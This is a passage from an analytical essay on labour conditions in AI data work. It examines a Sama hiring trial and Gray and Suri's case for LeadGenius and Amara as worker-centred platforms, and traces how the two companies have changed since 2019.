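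The trial supports part of this argument. During the study, Sama won a large contract and needed to hire quickly, so for three months it required everyone the researchers admitted to the course to get a job referral too. This is why the group that received both was nearly twice as large as the others. One client's contract had changed how many people the company could offer work to. The poor results for training alone also support the argument, since most of the benefit depended on a job being available afterwards.

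But competition had not eliminated the benefit to workers. The people referred to Sama were still earning considerably more after two and a half years, while the company sold to clients such as Google and Walmart. The trial is consistent with Muldoon and colleagues' argument that the market limits the good such a company does, but not with the stronger claim that impact sourcing is only a marketing story.

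The trial ended in 2020, and the fieldwork took place three years later. Conditions at Sama may have worsened in between, or the company may have combined good relative pay with harsh management throughout. Finding out which is true would require interviews from the earlier period or a new earnings study, preferably along with a comparison to a Nairobi outsourcing firm that has no social mission.

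Price competition gives a firm an obvious reason to hold down wages and avoid long contracts, but it is less clear why it would lead to harassment, which doesn't save the company money. Insecure contracts might make workers afraid to report harassment, but weak management could be just as important. The study covers only one company, so it is difficult to tell how much the market was responsible for and how much Sama's managers could have fixed.

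Muldoon and colleagues carried out their research for Fairwork, a project that studies working conditions and then asks companies to improve them. Sama made numerous changes after the team presented its preliminary results, which supports the researchers' view that outside pressure works. The changes also suggest that Sama had more room to improve than the researchers' account of the market implies, since it was still competing for the same kind of contracts when it made them.

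CloudFactory presumably faces similar pressure on prices, because it too sells AI data work from low-wage countries. How it responds depends on its clients, investors and managers. Sama's results are a reason to ask CloudFactory about contract length, take-home pay and how workers can complain, but they don't show what CloudFactory's answers would be.

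## Do Gray and Suri offer these platforms as a model, and has it lasted?

Gray and Suri offer LeadGenius and Amara as models of how to organize on-demand work. But they don't think well-meaning companies can solve its problems alone, and most of the remedies they propose depend on law or public money. Both platforms have survived since the book came out and now sell services that use AI. Neither has made clear how this has affected its workers.

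### What Gray and Suri claim for the two platforms

In their reader's guide, Gray and Suri write that on-demand work "need not be ghostly" and that the two platforms "offer models for how to support teams". They give a business reason as well as a moral one, arguing that when a platform helps workers connect and rewards them for teaching one another, the quality of the work can improve, along with customer satisfaction and earnings.

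This is most plausible for complex work. A LeadGenius researcher who can't tell which manager makes the buying decisions can ask a teammate, and the customer gets a better lead. For simple tasks, customers can get accurate results another way. Gray and Suri explain in the book that task platforms rely on redundancy, because if enough people answer the same question, the majority answer is probably right. A customer who can buy several cheap answers from strangers has less reason to pay for a team with a manager.

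Gray was especially enthusiastic about Amara, which she called "a wonderful example of what we could be doing differently" in her 2019 talk at Data & Society. She liked that Amara had organized its paid work around an existing community of volunteers. This also makes Amara hard to copy, since a startup that begins with investors and customers has no such community.

In the book, Gray and Suri credit Amara's "worker-centered focus" with letting Virginia, the project manager who learned Arabic and French there, turn ghost work into decent employment. But their next example, Gowri, a 23-year-old in the Indian town of Erode, used MTurk in much the same way, practicing her English and typing in the hope of a job in finance. Workers can evidently learn on a platform that does nothing to teach them, so Virginia's progress is only partial evidence for Amara's design.

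### Why good companies are not enough

Gray and Suri write in the guide that even when platforms have "the best of intentions", workers bear a disproportionate share of the costs of the digital economy. A traditional employer paid to recruit, train and keep its staff. Gray and Suri argue that on-demand platforms have shifted these costs to workers, who use their own time to find tasks and learn how to do them. LeadGenius took on some of these costs by paying people to train others. But most of its workers also used other platforms, where its policies did not protect them.

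Gray told the audience at Data & Society that consumers could help by boycotting companies that treat workers badly. She credited such pressure with bringing about the Bangladesh Accord, an agreement on garment factory safety. But she said that asking businesses to be kind or relying on consumers would never be enough, and she called for regulation and a new way of classifying employment.

Gray bases her proposals on the idea of a labor commons. A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a pasture, and it can collapse if everyone uses it and nobody maintains it. She sees the pool of available workers as a commons because any company can draw on it for an hour or a month, but none is responsible for keeping those workers healthy, trained and able to pay their bills between jobs.

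She also argues that people contribute to the commons just by being available. A passenger who opens the Uber app and sees plenty of cars nearby is more likely to request a ride. All of those drivers helped make the service attractive, but only one gets the fare. The experimentalists contribute in the same way, because their accounts add to a task platform's head count.

Gray says it therefore makes business sense for companies to support the pool, but this is the weaker part of the argument. Overgrazing eventually leaves every farmer without grass, while a platform may never run short of workers if newcomers keep replacing those who burn out. Each company also has a reason to let its competitors pay for health care and training. The commons analogy better supports requiring all companies to contribute than expecting them to do so voluntarily, which is consistent with Gray's call for regulation.

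### The reforms

The first gap is in benefits. In the United States, health insurance and paid leave often come with a full-time job, and Gray and Suri cite government figures showing that only 52 percent of employers sponsor any workplace benefits. Someone who works 15 hours a week on one platform and 20 on another may work a full week without qualifying for any benefits. Gray and Suri want a safety net that doesn't depend on where or how long a person works. In her talk, Gray centered it on health care and continuing education. She also wanted towns to provide co-working spaces, because she had seen so many home workstations that were bad for people's backs and necks.

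Gray also proposed paying every working-age adult a retainer, a regular sum that would let people stop work to have a child or care for a relative and return when they were ready. It would have given Zaffar an income during his month away from LeadGenius. It would also pay people for waiting. Gray has warned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that the flexibility of task work is often illusory because workers have to be constantly vigilant.

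A retainer would look much like a universal basic income, but Gray dislikes the usual argument for a basic income, which she thinks treats recipients as poor souls who "can't outrun the robots". She wants to pay people because the economy needs them to be available. The reason for a payment may affect whether voters support it, but not how much it costs. Gray did not propose an amount.

Gray said she would like to "completely blow up employment classification as we know it". She argued that few people in the world have ever had a full-time job with benefits, so the law should start from temporary and part-time work. She suggested beginning with the United States and the European Union, which already regulate multinationals.

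Microsoft's own history shows why the existing categories are a problem. In 1992, a group of its long-term temps sued for the same benefits as permanent staff. The company settled in 2000, paying $97 million to roughly 8,000 people. Gray and Suri write that because the case was settled, it never fully resolved what kind of workers the temps were or what protections they deserved.

In his Jotwell review, Bodie found this part of the book frustrating because Gray and Suri are vague about their new classification beyond saying that it should not focus on full-time work. He would have started with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US law on wages and hours, which defines employing people as "suffering or permitting" them to work. His criticism is particularly relevant to LeadGenius, because without a definition we can't tell whether the reform would have let the company keep its American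 workers.

The remaining reforms deal with problems that one good platform cannot fix for people who work on several:

- **Nonpayment.** Gray and Suri want penalties for companies that pay late, fail to pay or misclassify workers. Few people can afford to pursue a claim over a few dollars, so a company risks little by ignoring them. Bodie reports that the book also suggests unions or similar bodies to match workers with jobs and take up their grievances.
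- **Reputation.** A worker's ratings usually stay with the platform that issued them. An Amara linguist with years of excellent reviews could look like a beginner anywhere else, which makes it costly to leave. Gray and Suri want workers to own these records and take them along.
- **Suppliers.** Large companies often get their task workers through outside vendors, as Microsoft does for UHRS. Gray said companies should make sure that their vendors provide health care, and that this would not happen without regulation. In Northwestern Qatar's *Behind the Screen*, a researcher describes a voluntary version, in which a project certifies consumer-facing companies that give it access to their suppliers.

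### Can a double bottom line survive competition?

At the 2019 event, the moderator, Sareeta Amrute, asked Dean Jansen of Amara how he answered people who said that a double bottom line was a nice idea but could not sustain a business. Jansen said that it depended on what one meant by sustainable, and asked, "Sustainability for whom and for what?" He said that when Amara entered the translation business, the established companies had very high margins, and that some companies at the cheaper end of the market were among the most profitable in history. Amrute said that Jansen was too polite to name MTurk, so she would.

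Jansen makes a good point about margins. If a translation company keeps a large share of what customers pay, a competitor that accepts a smaller share can pay its linguists more without raising prices. Amara was well placed to do this because it belongs to a nonprofit and has no shareholders expecting a return. LeadGenius had investors, so it had less freedom to accept lower profits.

His point about MTurk is less convincing. Amazon could afford to subsidize the people who work there, but requesters set the prices, and they can usually find someone willing to work for less. A competitor with higher wages would need requesters willing to pay more.

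If treating workers well reliably increased profits, more platforms should be doing it by now. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a Fairwork study in which none of 15 digital labor platforms scored above the "bare minimum". Some managers may not have noticed the benefits of better conditions, but the result is easier to explain if those benefits are small or go mainly to workers and customers.

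### How good is the evidence?

Gray and Suri base their case for the two platforms on fieldwork that was unusually thorough but not designed to measure the platforms' effects. They write that studying four platforms showed them that their conclusions "hold broadly across the on-demand economy". That is reasonable for patterns they saw on all four, such as a small core of workers doing most of the work. But their conclusions about mission-driven platforms come from only two, which they selected as examples of better design.

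Both platforms also cooperated with the research. Tran, writing for Amara, thanked Gray and Suri for their "thoughtfulness and great care" and said the book presented Amara On Demand as "a promising and alternative path for crowdwork". An organization that expected harsh findings might not have let researchers in, so companies that agree to take part are probably better than average. Jansen also had professional ties to Gray. Data & Society's online profile, *Dean Jansen*, lists him as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Gray was a fellow. This makes independent confirmation more important, though it doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

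Gray explained in her talk that the team found volunteers for interviews by asking people at the end of its surveys. Those who agreed may have liked the work more than those who declined. The team recruited the same way on MTurk and UHRS, so any resulting bias alone cannot explain the difference between the platforms.

A comparison group would have been more useful. The researchers did not follow similar linguists at Amara and at an ordinary translation agency, or assign some sales projects to teams and others to people working alone. The second experiment would have tested whether collaboration improves quality. The main evidence that it does is what workers and founders told the researchers, and the fact that Amara covered its costs in 2015.

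Publishers Weekly's review of *Ghost Work* mentions Gray and Suri's jobs at Microsoft. Those jobs could have made them reluctant to criticize the company, but gave them no obvious reason to flatter LeadGenius or Amara. They do discuss the lawsuit against Microsoft at some length, and Gray said in her talk that large technology companies account for the workers on their internal platforms as something they buy, like paper. Gray and Suri's jobs are more relevant to their proposed reforms, several of which would spread the cost of supporting workers across society instead of requiring companies such as Microsoft to hire them.

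Reviewers said more about the workers' stories and the proposed reforms than about the two platforms. Bodie praised the fieldwork and agreed that the problems of ghost work are neither intractable nor inevitable, but he did not assess whether LeadGenius or Amara was a good model. The *San Francisco Review of Books*, in a review excerpted on the *Ghost Work* website, called the book "remarkably positive" and "a glass half full book", given all the difficulties it describes.

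### LeadGenius since 2019

LeadGenius is still in business under its own name, but its founders no longer run it. *LeadGenius*, a page on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, lists Anand Kulkarni and Prayag Narula as former founders. The current chief executive is Mark Godley. In July 2023, LeadGenius (2023) announced that it had bought the software of WhoKnows, a predictive analytics company.

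LeadGenius still advertises a social goal. On its web page *Your Global Partner*, it promises "ethical crowdsourcing with fair, local wages" and says its team includes researchers in over 30 countries. It already had a policy of tying pay to local wages when it was called MobileWorks. But the promise doesn't specify an amount, and it is unclear whether researchers still have the weekly hours, paid mentoring and junior manager posts that Gray and Suri described.

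The size of the workforce is also uncertain. The Index Project's *LeadGenius*, an entry for a 2017 design award, describes hundreds of researchers from "slums, villages, and cities" in 40 countries. The venture capital firm SJF Ventures lists 360 people in 33 countries in an undated profile. Gray and Suri counted 45 countries. The numbers might reflect a decline, but the sources may not be counting the same people.

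AI has changed what LeadGenius sells. According to its homepage, *Find Buyers Ready to Say Yes*, AI now processes the raw material and people check the results for accuracy. In *The Next Chapter for LeadGenius*, Rahn (2026), a marketing executive at the company, writes that AI is making standard sales data cheap and interchangeable, and that new competitors are offering adequate results at lower prices. LeadGenius is therefore moving into "audience data", which means working out which groups of people a customer should advertise to and when. It plans to keep doing custom research on companies and contacts that are hard to find.

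Rahn was writing for customers and does not discuss how this might affect the researchers. It could leave them with more interesting work, but it could also remove the simpler tasks on which newcomers learned the job. LeadGenius's teams depended on experienced people training newcomers.

### Amara since 2019

Amara still belongs to the nonprofit Participatory Culture Foundation, as Amara (2026) confirmed in an update to its legal terms. Its paid service, Amara On Demand, still operates. But on April 30, 2026, Amara closed the free public workspace where anyone could subtitle a video. It said in *An Important Transition* (2026) that it wanted to focus its resources on better tools, including ones for dubbing and for describing video to blind people.

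The closure affects what Gray admired most about Amara, its origin in an open community of volunteers. People can no longer pick a video in the public workspace and begin. They can still volunteer by joining a team run by an organization that uses Amara, which is close to how Carmela started, with TED Talks.

Amara argues in the same announcement that automatic captions are "riddled with errors" and that only human experts can produce high-quality ones. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells human captioning, but it also sells AI captions and subtitles, and has advertised the AI captions in more than 30 languages. Its editor supports over 400 languages, so human linguists are likely to keep the most work in those for which AI developers have little data. Amara has not said how many linguists it now pays each month or what they earn, so the effect on their income is unknown.

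Gray and Suri made their case for the two platforms in 2019, and it is unclear whether either researcher has changed their mind since. Some of Gray's technical assumptions are now out of date. She told Data & Society that interpreting video robustly was far beyond what computers could do. But she also said that the tasks would change, which the book calls the "paradox of automation's last mile". Each time software takes over a task, people find more ambitious uses for it, and these create new work that software cannot yet do.

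The changes at LeadGenius and Amara fit that prediction so far. But new work doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. A Spanish linguist whose captioning assignments go to software gains nothing from new demand for an Indigenous language she doesn't speak.
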